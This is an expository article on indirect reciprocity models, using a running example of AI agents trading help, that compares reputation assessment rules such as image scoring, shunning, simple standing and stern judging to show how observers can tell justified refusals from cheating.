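# How Cooperative AI Agents Can Tell Justified Punishment from Defection

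## The game, the reputation record and two kinds of refusal

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because third parties help those who have a good reputation. Biologists and economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with evolutionary game theory, a way of modeling which behaviors spread in a population when successful individuals have more descendants or imitators. They first wanted to explain why people help strangers they may never meet again. The same question arises for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own and deal with other programs as they do so. In both cases, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat looks like a cheat itself, because it too is withholding help.

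Suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, work for different owners and trade help, such as checking a long calculation. Each check takes the helper a little computing time and saves the other agent a good deal. A accepts help from several agents. Then B, which has always helped when asked, asks A to check a calculation, and A refuses. Later A asks C for help, and C, which knows that A refused B, refuses too. A fourth agent, D, sees only C's refusal and must soon decide whether to help C.

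If D judges only by what it saw, it will conclude that C cheated. To conclude that C's refusal was justified, D must at least know that A deserved to be refused. But A cheated B only if B deserved help, and tracing the matter all the way back would require the history of the whole group. Most models avoid this by keeping a record in which each agent has a label, good or bad, that observers update after each action. D then needs only A's label at the time C refused, not the history behind it. However, any mistake or lie that went into the label also affects D's judgment.

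### The donation game

The standard model of such encounters is the donation game, which randomly pairs two members of a large population, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can either help or refuse. If it helps, it loses c and the recipient gains a larger amount b. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping leaves the donor at −1 and the recipient at 5, while refusing leaves both at 0. Most papers call helping cooperation and refusing defection.

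In a single encounter, the donor does better by refusing, because it gets 0 instead of −1 and the recipient has no move that could change its decision. *Three essays on indirect reciprocity* (Marietta Leina, 2024) shows that refusal is the only equilibrium of the one-off game, meaning the only state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. This outcome is wasteful, because two agents that each helped the other once would both finish with 4. Repeating the game does not fix this by itself. If all the others help unconditionally, an agent that always refuses collects 5 whenever it is the recipient and never loses the 1. Unconditional help therefore does not last, and help has to depend on what the recipient has done before.

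Under direct reciprocity, a donor's decision to help depends on what the recipient did to the donor, so B helps A because A once helped B. This works when the same two agents keep meeting. Under indirect reciprocity, the decision depends on what the recipient did to others, and the reward for helping comes from a third party. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes direct reciprocity as relying on an individual's own memory and indirect reciprocity as relying on a group's collective memory. Odouard and Price (2022) point out in *Tit for Tattling* that agents who cannot watch every interaction must tell one another about reputations, and that most models assume they do so truthfully.

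People behave this way when money is at stake. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. A donor saw all the receiver's earlier choices, then decided whether to give up 2 francs so that the receiver got 4. Although the students knew that the receiver would have no chance to repay them, they gave more readily to those who had given to others.

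### Action rules and assessment rules

A model must specify how donors use reputations and how those reputations are formed. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) call this combination a social norm, which consists of an action rule and an assessment rule. The action rule determines what a donor does, given the reputations involved. The assessment rule determines how observers update the donor's reputation after they see the action; the recipient's reputation doesn't change. In most of these models, reputations are either good or bad. Under the most familiar action rule, a donor called a discriminator helps good recipients and refuses bad ones.

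Assessment rules differ in how much information they use, and researchers sort them into orders accordingly.

| Order of the rule | Information it uses | What D needs in order to judge C | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The donor's action | That C refused | 4 |
| Second | The action and the recipient's reputation | Also A's reputation at the time | 16 |
| Third | The action and both reputations | Also C's own reputation beforehand | 256 |

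The last column counts every way of assigning "good" or "bad" to each possible combination of facts. There are also 16 action rules, under which a donor may consider its own reputation as well as the recipient's. For instance, a donor may help anyone while its own reputation is bad. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, multiplies these 16 rules by the 256 assessment rules to get 4,096 conceivable strategies and remarks that most are nonsensical.

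No first-order rule can solve D's problem. The best known, image scoring, rates every helper as good and every refuser as bad. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), a study of agents that learn whom to help, observes that image scoring cannot distinguish a punitive refusal from exploitation. A second-order rule can make that distinction. Helping a good recipient is plainly good and refusing one is plainly bad, but opinions differ on how to judge agents who help or refuse a bad recipient. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) wrote that it was still unclear how to assess those who refuse to help the bad.

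None of these rules depends on the agent's motive. Under a second-order rule that excuses refusals of bad recipients, C keeps its good reputation if A's label was bad, even if C refused out of stinginess and had never heard of B. In this literature, "justified" means that an action fits the recipient's reputation, whatever the agent's reasons.

Glynatsi and colleagues calculate that in a population of discriminators with a second-order assessment rule, a good reputation is worth exactly b (here 5) more than a bad one. An agent keeps its reputation until its next turn as donor, when observers judge it again. If it is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, it will be a recipient once, on average, before then. That turn brings 5 to a good agent and nothing to a bad one. When the record is accurate, a donor facing a good recipient therefore does better by helping, because it gives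 up 1 to keep a reputation worth 5 more than a bad one.

### Stability, observers and errors

A norm is evolutionarily stable when agents who follow it earn more than those using any rare deviating strategy. To test this, a modeller takes a population in which everyone follows the norm, adds a few agents that act differently, and compares what the two groups earn. A stable norm doesn't necessarily produce cooperation. For example, "always refuse" is stable because a good reputation brings no benefit where nobody helps, so agents have no reason to help others to gain one. A norm worth having is stable and also produces a lot of help.

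Under public assessment, all agents share one opinion of each agent. One observer may watch each encounter and pass on a verdict that the rest adopt. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own opinion of the others, and these opinions can differ. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), for example, a donor acts on its own view of the recipient and of itself, and other agents may hold a different view of both. If C thinks A is bad and D thinks A is good, C refuses to help A and considers the refusal justified, but D, applying the same rule, marks C as a defector.

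Three kinds of error can occur. In an execution error, a donor intends to help but fails, perhaps because it has run out of resources. In a perception error, an observer misreads the action. Glynatsi and colleagues focus on perception errors in which a refusal looks like help, since a cheat has an obvious reason to disguise what it did. In an assessment error, the observer sees the action correctly but records the wrong reputation.

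### Withholding help and paying to punish

C punished A by refusing to help. C kept the 1 it would have given up, and A did not receive the 5. A justified refusal like this one means withholding help from a recipient with a bad reputation. In much of the literature, the term is justified defection or justified punishment.

Costly punishment is a separate action in which an agent pays to reduce another agent's payoff. In the version that Glynatsi and colleagues add to the donation game, the donor gives up an amount α and the recipient loses an amount β. With α = 1 and β = 3 as illustrative values, the donor's three options look like this:

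| C's action toward A | Effect on C | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Help | −1 | +5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Costly punishment | −1 | −3 |

Most of the literature uses "punishment" to mean only the middle row, because a donor in the plain donation game can only help or refuse, which makes refusal the only available sanction. Sasaki and colleagues describe the bad as those "who should be punished by refusal of help". *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) uses "justified punishment" for a donor who defects against a recipient in bad standing and keeps a good reputation. Authors who mean costly punishment have to add it as a third move. For example, *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) lets the donor choose among cooperation, defection and punishment.

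Staying with refusal also has a theoretical advantage. If punishing costs money, each agent would rather leave it to others, and Sigmund notes that those who decline to punish generally go unpunished themselves. Refusal avoids this problem at the moment of choice because it saves the punisher money. Any cost comes later, through the reputation record. If D judges by the action alone, C has saved 1 but lost a reputation worth 5.

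People seem to prefer the less demanding sanction, withholding help, when they could also punish directly. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports a field experiment in which 19.8% of people punished a violator directly when they had no opportunity to give or withhold help, but only 9.4% did when they had one. Only 13.0% helped someone who had committed a small violation, and 11.8% helped someone who had committed a large one. In an earlier experiment at the same location, 42.9% had helped a person who had violated nothing. This comparison is between two separate experiments, but their conditions were identical.

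When C gives up resources to harm A, D can rule out that C was merely saving its own resources, though D may still wonder whether A deserved it. A refusal leaves both questions open, so it is harder to recognise as punishment, even though it takes fewer resources to carry out.

### Good standing and image scoring

The idea of judging a refusal by its target goes back to the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. Sugden (2005) explains in *Free Riders*, a chapter of the book's later edition, that in a one-off dilemma the players' only problem is enforcing an agreement that both would like to make. Good standing lets a population enforce such agreements without an outside authority.

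Marietta Leina, whose thesis Sugden co-supervised, states the rule formally. Every agent is in good or bad standing. When the recipient is in good standing, the donor ends up in good standing if it helps and in bad standing if it refuses. When the recipient is in bad standing, the donor's standing stays the same whether it helps or refuses. Donors follow the discriminator's rule of helping recipients in good standing and refusing those in bad standing. In the example, A falls into bad standing by refusing B, C refuses A and remains in good standing, and D ought to help C. A can recover only by helping someone in good standing.

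She also works out when an agent is better off following the rule. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, every agent has a partner in each round, and all agents begin in good standing. A donor that helps loses c now and can expect (b − c)/2 in each later round, since it will be donor half the time and recipient the other half. A donor that refuses now and in every later round gets nothing more. Helping is therefore better if δ > 2c/(b + c), which is 1/3 when b = 5 and c = 1. If only half of the agents find a partner in any round, the threshold rises to 1/2. However, if all agents start in bad standing, nobody qualifies for help, so nobody can earn good standing and no one ever helps.

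*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) presents a simpler model than Sugden's, which was published twelve years earlier. Each player has a score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A strategy is a threshold k, and a player helps if the recipient's score is at least k. In the first simulation, 100 players went through 125 random encounters per generation, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, and left offspring in proportion to their earnings. The same two players hardly ever met twice. After 166 generations, only the strategy k = 0 remained, which helps newcomers and anyone else whose score is not below zero. Nowak and Sigmund also derived that cooperation requires the chance of knowing a recipient's score to exceed c/b, which is one in five in the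 running example.

Nowak and Sigmund's score ignores who the recipient is, so C would lose a point for refusing A, just as A lost one for refusing B. Under Sugden's alternative, a player may refuse someone in bad standing without losing its own good standing. Nowak and Sigmund wrote, in the same year they published their score, that they thought Sugden's rule was a good approximation to how indirect reciprocity really works.

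## Image scoring and why it penalises punishers

Nowak and Sigmund themselves acknowledged in 1998 that under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score.

### Cycles in the longer simulations

Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation ended with only the k = 0 strategy. It had no mutation, so a strategy that died out could not come back. They then let one offspring in a thousand adopt a random strategy and raised encounters to 300 per generation. Cooperation now came and went in endless cycles. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers slowly replaced the discriminators, and defectors returned to exploit the unconditional helpers. Unconditional helpers replaced discriminators by chance. Once the defectors had gone, discriminators helped everyone too, so both strategies earned the same and their numbers drifted. When Nowak and Sigmund excluded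 unconditional helpers, cooperative populations lasted much longer.

When information was scarce, cooperation was less common in larger groups. In a version where about ten randomly chosen agents saw each encounter, cooperative strategies (those with k at or below zero) made up on average 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

Nowak and Sigmund also let donors take their own score into account. Donors who considered both scores helped in 55% to 80% of encounters, depending on the version, but those who considered only their own helped in fewer than 0.1%. Cooperation therefore depends on donors checking the recipient's score.

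The biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected in 2001 that a self-interested donor has no reason to check the recipient's reputation. If agent C refuses to help agent A, a known cheat, it saves 1 but loses a reputation worth 5, so it should help. The same is true of any other recipient, so agent C should help everyone, and defectors can easily exploit a population that helps everyone.

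If nobody ever makes a mistake, this temptation seldom arises, because a population of discriminators contains no bad recipients. *A tale of two defectors* (2003), by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd, adds errors to the model. Image scoring then cannot support indirect reciprocity, but Sugden's standing rule can. Panchanathan and Boyd attribute the difference to the information each rule uses. Image scorers need to know only what others did, while those who judge by standing also need to know about intent. Models with good and bad labels use the recipient's label in place of intent.

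### The two-part stability test

Glynatsi and colleagues derived a general test that makes this objection precise. Let R(X,A) be the chance that observers judge a donor good after it takes action A toward a recipient with reputation X. The reputation is G (good) or B (bad), and the action is C (cooperate by helping) or D (defect by refusing to help). These letters do not refer to the four agents in the example.

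In a population of discriminators whose assessment rule ignores the donor's own reputation, being good is worth b more than being bad. A donor that helps pays c and then has a chance R(X,C) of holding that advantage, so helping is worth R(X,C)b − c. Refusing costs nothing and is worth R(X,D)b. The norm is stable if a donor does best by helping the good and refusing the bad, which gives two conditions:

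- Helping a good recipient pays if [R(G,C) − R(G,D)]b > c.
- Refusing a bad recipient pays if [R(B,C) − R(B,D)]b < c.

The left-hand side is the average gain in a donor's reputation from helping instead of refusing. This gain must exceed the cost of helping when the recipient is good and be less than that cost when the recipient is bad. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a norm of this kind is evolutionarily stable exactly when both conditions hold, so a modeller doesn't have to test the 15 other action rules individually. Deviant assessment rules don't matter either, because a few agents cannot change how everyone else assigns reputations.

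The test also works when observers miss some actions. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) considers observers who see only some actions and otherwise leave the donor's reputation as it was. If they see half the actions, a good reputation lasts twice as long and is worth 10 instead of 5, but each action is half as likely to affect it. These two effects cancel, so the conditions stay the same.

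Under image scoring without errors, R is 1 for any helper and 0 for any refuser, so both left-hand sides equal 5. Because 5 is more than 1, the first condition holds and the second fails.

No other first-order rule can do better. If observers ignore the recipient, then R(G,C) equals R(B,C) and R(G,D) equals R(B,D), so the two left-hand sides are always equal, but one would have to be above c and the other below it. A rule that judges each donor by a single action must consider the recipient if donors are to gain both by helping good recipients and by refusing bad ones.

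### How bad reputations spread

Errors also damage the reputations of agents that did not make them. If agent B tries to help but fails, observers mark it as bad. The next discriminator to meet agent B refuses to help it and is marked as bad too, as is the discriminator that then refuses to help that one. Sasaki and colleagues describe a bad image under this rule as contagious and call the resulting collapse the "Scoring dilemma".

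To find where the process ends, let h be the share of agents with a good reputation. Write R(G) for the chance that observers judge a discriminator good after it meets a good recipient, and R(B) for the chance after it meets a bad one. The share stops changing when

h = h·R(G) + (1 − h)·R(B).

Suppose that 2% of attempts to help fail and that observers record the wrong reputation 2% of the time. A discriminator who meets a good recipient tries to help. It ends up with a good reputation if the help succeeds and the record is right, or if the help fails and the record is wrong, so R(G) = 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608. A discriminator who meets a bad recipient refuses, and only a wrong record can leave it with a good reputation, so R(B) = 0.02. The share of the population with a good reputation, h, is then 0.02/0.0592, or about 0.34. About two thirds of the population have a bad reputation,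 although everyone follows the norm.

Making errors rarer hardly changes this result. When both error rates equal a small number ε, a donor who meets a good recipient gets a bad name with a chance of about 2ε, since either error is enough to cause it. A donor who meets a bad recipient gets a good name with a chance of ε. The two effects balance when 2h = 1 − h, so h tends to one third as the errors shrink to zero. Rarer errors do slow the decline. If everyone starts out good, the population covers half the distance to its final state in about a dozen turns per donor at 2% errors and in about 230 turns at 0.1%.

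The remaining third got their reputations through mistakes in the record. If only execution errors occur, R(B) is zero and a discriminator who meets bad recipients cannot repair a bad reputation. The share of good agents then falls to zero, and all help stops.

### Shunning passes the test and helps no more

Shunning is an assessment rule under which observers call a donor good only for helping a good recipient. A donor that meets a bad recipient is therefore judged bad whether it helps or refuses. This makes R(B,C) and R(B,D) equal in the second condition, so the left-hand side is 0 and refusing the bad is the better choice because it saves the cost of helping. The first condition is the same as under image scoring. With 2% errors of both kinds, it holds whenever b is more than about 1.06 times c, so shunning is stable above that ratio.

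It nevertheless produces the same h. Image scoring and shunning differ only in how they judge donors who help bad recipients, and discriminators never intend to do that. In a population of discriminators, both rules therefore give 0.9608 for R(G) and 0.02 for R(B), and about one request in three succeeds. However, an agent that breaks the norm fares differently under the two rules. The table shows what a single agent earns from one turn as donor and one as recipient when all the others are discriminators, with b = 5, c = 1 and the same error rates.

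| The agent's strategy | Chance of being good, image scoring | Payoff, image scoring | Chance of being good, shunning | Payoff, shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 34% | 1.32 | 34% | 1.32 |
| Helps everyone | 96% | 3.73 | 34% | 0.68 |
| Helps no one | 2% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.10 |

Under image scoring, an agent that helps everyone earns almost three times as much as the discriminators around it. Selection therefore favors unconditional helpers until defectors can invade, whereas in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles those helpers had to spread by chance. Under shunning, helping bad agents lowers an unconditional helper's payoff and brings it no benefit, so discriminators are not displaced in a population where each agent would earn nearly 4 if everyone helped.

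Cooperation does not start easily under either rule. Sasaki and colleagues calculate that discriminators can spread in a population of defectors only if they make up more than c/(λb) of it. Here λ is the chance that help succeeds multiplied by one minus twice the assessment error rate. With the numbers above, the threshold is 21% under both rules.

### The defence of scoring

The main argument for image scoring is that observers need little information, since agent D needs only a list of agent C's actions. Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, note that almost all higher-order rules rely on agents to build reputations and pass them on truthfully. If that work takes even a little effort, agents face a new dilemma over who will do it, and cooperation can fail at that stage instead. Image scoring also prevents disagreements about the recipient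 when assessments are private, because observers ignore the recipient. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which many people seemed to judge by actions alone.

Berger and Grüne also argue that the instability comes from recording only one past action. In their model, a donor sees a random sample of the recipient's past choices and helps if the sample contains no more than a set number of refusals. With a sample of one and an execution error rate α, a population that helps at rate p will next help at rate (1 − α)p, which is always lower than p, so help dies out. With a sample of two or more, an agent can overlook an isolated refusal, and cooperation can be evolutionarily stable.

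Suppose b = 5, c = 1 and execution errors occur 2% of the time. Each donor looks at three past actions and refuses only if at least two were refusals. Under their formulas, the population then helps 97.9% of the time, and the maximum possible is 98%. This strategy is stable against stricter and more lenient ones if b is between about 3.5 and 8.4 times c. Outside that range, agents with a different threshold can invade.

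The result refutes the claim that scoring can never be stable when donors make mistakes. But in this example a discriminator earns only slightly more than an unconditional helper (3.9147 against 3.9142 per pair of turns), and chance could easily outweigh that difference in a small population. Berger and Grüne also assume that newcomers get the benefit of the doubt, include no assessment errors, and leave open how likely a population is to reach a stable state. Agents still cannot tell punishment from cheating under this rule. An agent can punish occasionally without being taken for a cheat, but one that happens to meet several cheats in a row and punishes them will look like a cheat itself.

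Another defence keeps a single action on record and makes the judgment partly random. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues call this rule generous scoring in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (2021). Observers always judge a helper good, and they judge a refuser good with a fixed probability. In a large population without errors, that probability is 1 − c/b, or 80% in the running example. A refuser has a 20% risk of losing a reputation worth 5. This expected loss of 1 equals what the refuser saves by not helping, so helping and refusing have the same expected payoff whoever the recipient is.

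Generous scoring stops bad reputations from spreading. With 2% errors of both kinds, the forgiveness probability falls slightly to 79%, and about 97% of agents have good reputations, compared with 34% under ordinary image scoring. In a population of 50 with b = 5, c = 1 and no errors, generous scoring can sustain cooperation if two agents who have just met have a 0.5% chance of meeting again, while the equivalent strategy in direct reciprocity needs a 20% chance. Schmid and colleagues prove that no alternative strategy can earn more against generous scoring, however much information it uses. Agents needn't calculate the forgiveness probability, since simulated populations came close to such strategies by trial and imitation.

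However, Glynatsi and colleagues classify generous scoring as an equalizer, a norm under which anyone who deviates earns the same as those who follow it. In their test, both left-hand sides equal c, when one should be above it and the other below. The norm is an equilibrium but isn't evolutionarily stable, so other strategies can drift in. In simulations by Schmid and colleagues, cooperation through indirect reciprocity fell quickly once more than one new strategy appeared per generation. It also needed reliable information about third parties.

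Generous scoring therefore only partly answers Leimar and Hammerstein's objection. Observers forgive agent C for refusing the cheat at the same rate as they forgive agent A for refusing agent B, which had always helped. Neither agent loses by refusing any longer, so a donor has no material reason to prefer helping the good and refusing the bad to any other course.

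## Standing and stern judging

Generous scoring protects agent C only by treating agent A just as leniently. To excuse C but condemn A, observers must consider whom each agent refused. The table shows how the three best-known second-order rules do this, with image scoring for comparison.

| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
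|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The rules differ only in how they rate donors who meet bad recipients. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* therefore identifies each rule by two numbers: the chance that helping a bad recipient earns a good reputation and the chance that refusing to help one does. Stern judging is (0, 1), simple standing is (1, 1), image scoring is (1, 0) and shunning is (0, 0).

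Suppose everyone in the running example starts with a good reputation. A refuses B, so A becomes bad under all four rules. Then C refuses A. Under image scoring and shunning, C becomes bad too. D refuses C when C next needs help, and D also becomes bad. Under simple standing and stern judging, C stays good, D helps C, and the refusals stop there. If C had helped A instead, C would have kept its good reputation under image scoring and simple standing but lost it under stern judging and shunning.

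### Stability and the share of good agents

Simple standing and stern judging both pass the two-part stability test. With b = 5, c = 1 and no errors, a donor that helps a good recipient gives up 1 to keep a reputation worth 5, so helping is the better choice under either rule. Refusing to help a bad recipient is also better under either rule. Under simple standing, the donor will be good whatever it does, so helping would lose it 1 and gain it nothing. Under stern judging, helping would lose it both the 1 and a reputation worth 5.

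Errors weaken the incentive to help good recipients, because help sometimes fails and observers sometimes record the wrong reputation. If each kind of error occurs 2% of the time, the expected gain in reputation from helping falls from 5 to about 4.7, and both norms are stable when b is more than about 1.06 times c, the same threshold as for shunning. Glynatsi and colleagues derive a formula for this threshold that also accounts for observers mistaking refusals for help. If observers made that mistake 10% of the time, the threshold would rise to about 1.18.

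Simple standing and stern judging leave far more agents with good reputations than shunning does, because a discriminator that refuses a bad recipient now ends up good unless the record is wrong, which gives R(B) = 0.98 instead of 0.02. R(G), the chance of being judged good after meeting a good recipient, is still 0.9608. The share of good agents then settles where

h = 0.9608h + 0.98(1 − h),

so h = 0.98/1.0192, or about 96%. About 94% of requests for help succeed, compared with one in three under image scoring.

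Accidents no longer spread, either. If B tries to help and fails, the next donor may refuse to help B, but that donor keeps its good reputation. B will almost certainly regain its own good reputation on its next turn as donor, by helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one.

### Helping a known cheat

Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how observers judge a donor that helps a bad recipient. Discriminators never intend to do this, so a population of them looks the same under both rules. An agent that breaks the norm, however, can earn different amounts under the two rules. The table uses the same assumptions as the one for image scoring and shunning. The agent has one turn as donor and one as recipient among discriminators, with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors.

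| The agent's strategy | Chance of being good, simple standing | Payoff, simple standing | Chance of being good, stern judging | Payoff, stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 96% | 3.77 | 96% | 3.77 |
| Helps everyone | 96% | 3.73 | 93% | 3.55 |
| Helps no one | 6% | 0.28 | 6% | 0.28 |

Under image scoring, unconditional helpers earned almost three times as much as discriminators. Under simple standing and stern judging, they earn less than discriminators. The gap is only 0.04 under simple standing, which is the payoff they give up by helping the occasional bad recipient. Under stern judging, the gap is more than five times as large because they also lose their good reputation each time they help a bad recipient.

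Both gaps depend on the presence of bad recipients, so they shrink as errors become rarer. At error rates of 0.1%, an unconditional helper loses about 0.002 under simple standing and 0.012 under stern judging. In a small population, chance could easily outweigh either loss, and unconditional helpers could spread by drift, as they did in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles. This would do harm only if discriminators fell below 21% of the population, because only then do defectors outearn them. Sasaki and colleagues' formula gives this threshold for all four rules in this example. Stern judging counteracts the drift more strongly than simple standing does.

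The drawback of that protection is that observers condemn anyone who helps a recipient with a bad label, even when the label is wrong. Suppose B has a bad reputation only because its help once failed. Under simple standing, D can help B and keep its good reputation, losing only the payoff of 1 that it gives up by helping. Under stern judging, the same help would give D a bad reputation, and the next discriminator would refuse to help D. Stern judging therefore depends more on donors and observers having the same label for the recipient, so cooperation can collapse if each agent keeps its own opinions.

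Under either rule, an agent that helps no one has a good reputation 6% of the time, compared with 2% under image scoring, because it sometimes refuses a bad recipient and gets credit for a justified refusal. This happens rarely when most agents are cooperative. In a population made up entirely of defectors, however, half would have good reputations at any moment, since each one alternates between refusing good recipients, which makes it bad, and refusing bad ones, which makes it good.

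### Sugden's standing and simple standing

Considering the donor's own reputation can prevent these windfalls, and makes the rule third-order. Suppose A, which became bad by refusing B, now refuses a request from E, which also has a bad reputation. Simple standing and stern judging both restore A's reputation, although all it has done is refuse two agents in a row. Under Sugden's rule of good standing, A stays bad, because only a donor already in good standing keeps it when refusing someone in bad standing.

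The literature has two versions of this fuller rule. In the version Marietta Leina formalised, A stays bad whether it helps E or refuses. In the version Sasaki and colleagues call the original standing rule, A becomes good if it helps E and stays bad if it refuses, and under the action rule A helps. Under both versions and under simple standing, a good donor stays good whatever it does to a bad recipient, so the three rules differ only when donor and recipient are both bad.

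Such meetings are rare when 96% of agents are good, which may be why authors often write "standing" without specifying which version. The choice of version matters more when bad reputations are common.

### The leading eight

In the early 2000s, the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 combinations of an action rule and an assessment rule of up to third order. They looked for norms that are evolutionarily stable and keep cooperation high even when donors sometimes fail to help and observers sometimes report the wrong reputation. Eight qualified and are now known as the leading eight. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that the average payoff under these norms stays close to the maximum of b − c, even when the benefit b only slightly exceeds the cost c.

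All eight agree that any donor should help a good recipient, and that it becomes good by helping and bad by refusing. They also agree that a good donor should refuse a bad recipient and stays good when it does. The three remaining verdicts can each be good or bad, which gives the eight combinations in the table. The numbering and most of the names come from Glynatsi and colleagues.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor should do for a bad recipient |
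|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L7, staying or strict standing | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

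The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor has a reason to help a bad recipient only if helping would restore its reputation and refusing would not, which is true only under L1 and L2. L7 is Leina's version of Sugden's rule. L3 and L6 are the only second-order rules in the table, since the reputation they assign never depends on the donor's current one. Image scoring and shunning are missing because under both rules a good donor loses its reputation by refusing a bad recipient.

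Researchers usually summarise what the eight have in common as four principles, which *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* lists as follows:

- Maintenance of cooperation: a good donor helps a good recipient and stays good.
- Identification of defectors: any donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Justified punishment: a good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
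- Apology and forgiveness: a bad donor helps a good recipient and becomes good again.

In the running example, A's refusal to help B marks A as a defector, and C may then refuse to help A without harm to itself. A can make amends by helping B, D or any other good agent.

Glynatsi and colleagues' conditions show why bad reputations die out only if observers both excuse justified punishment and forgive bad agents who help good ones. This holds for rules that always give the same verdict on the same facts. Suppose a small share x of the population is bad and the rest is good. When each agent takes one turn as donor, about x of the good agents meet a bad recipient and refuse to help. If observers judged them bad for refusing, this would add about x to the bad share. Meanwhile, nearly all the existing bad agents meet good recipients and help them, which removes about x if observers forgive them.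 The additions and removals cancel, so bad reputations only move from one agent to another while errors keep adding more. This happens under image scoring, where observers forgive but don't excuse punishers. If observers excused punishers but never forgave, bad agents would stay bad and errors would keep adding to their number.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search assumed public assessment, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* points out. It also allowed only two labels and no randomness in the rules. Later searches have relaxed these restrictions.

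### The case for stern judging

All eight norms can sustain cooperation, so stability alone doesn't settle which one a population would adopt. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated competition between norms using 64 tribes of 64 agents, each tribe with its own assessment rule. Each rule assigned a verdict to each of the eight combinations of the donor's action and the two reputations. Agents could use any of the 16 action rules. In each generation, every agent met every other member of its tribe once, as donor or recipient with equal probability. Agents then copied the strategies of fellow members in proportion to those members' earnings. Execution and assessment errors each occurred 0.1% of the time.

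Occasionally, two tribes came into conflict. In one version the tribe with the higher average payoff won, and in others chance played a larger part. Some of the loser's verdicts then changed to match the winner's, and a few of the winner's members replaced members of the losing tribe. Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each value of b and recorded the last 1,000 of each simulation's 10,000 generations. Stern judging prevailed, and the kind of conflict affected only how quickly. The winning rule ignored the donor's own reputation, although the tribes could have used it.

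Pacheco and colleagues attribute this success to the rule's lack of ambiguity. In every encounter a donor has one good move and one bad move, so it can always recover or lose its good reputation in a single turn. Under simple standing, by contrast, both moves toward a bad recipient are good, and under shunning both are bad. They also compared four norms one at a time, with all 16 action rules present. Stern judging did best over a wide range of benefits, standing and simple standing performed similarly, and image scoring did considerably worse.

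Glynatsi and colleagues show that simple standing and stern judging have exactly the same stability threshold, and that L4, L7 and L8 are stable under at least as wide a range of conditions as stern judging, so a wider range of stability doesn't explain this advantage. They suggest that it comes from how much deviants lose. With all three kinds of error at 10%, they compared agents who follow each norm with agents who use any of the 15 other action rules. On average, the deviants fell further behind under stern judging, whether helping reduced the helper's payoff by a little or a lot. This explanation fits the tribal simulations, in which mutation and migration kept bringing in agents with other strategies, and a tribe that got rid of them quickly would have had higher average earnings.

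The simulations are therefore good evidence that stern judging does well when groups compete and share one reputation record. They are weaker evidence that a designer should prefer it to simple standing, because the difference between the two is small when reputations are public. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* describes a broad consensus that stern judging promotes the most cooperation among second-order norms and simple standing promotes almost as much, while shunning and image scoring generally can't raise cooperation above 50%.

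The ranking also depends on who meets whom. In *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017) placed 400 agents on a ring where each could help only its nearest neighbors. When the agents shared a record and the benefit of help was large enough, both simple standing and stern judging led to almost full cooperation, while shunning reached 60% at most. Simple standing was the most robust rule across all their conditions, which included private assessment.

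### Leaving the record unchanged

Sasaki and colleagues propose a rule called Staying, in which observers don't assess a donor who meets a bad recipient, and the donor keeps its previous label. When the recipient is good, observers judge the donor by its action, as under every other rule here. Under Staying, C would keep its good reputation after refusing A, and A would stay bad after refusing E.

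The resulting labels are almost the same as under L7, and Glynatsi and colleagues use the name Staying for L7 itself. But observers under L7 watch the encounter and record the donor's old label again, which gives them another chance to make a mistake. The rule that Sasaki and colleagues propose removes that source of error and saves effort, because observers needn't watch the encounter once they know that the recipient is bad. It also leaves less assessment work for agents to shirk.

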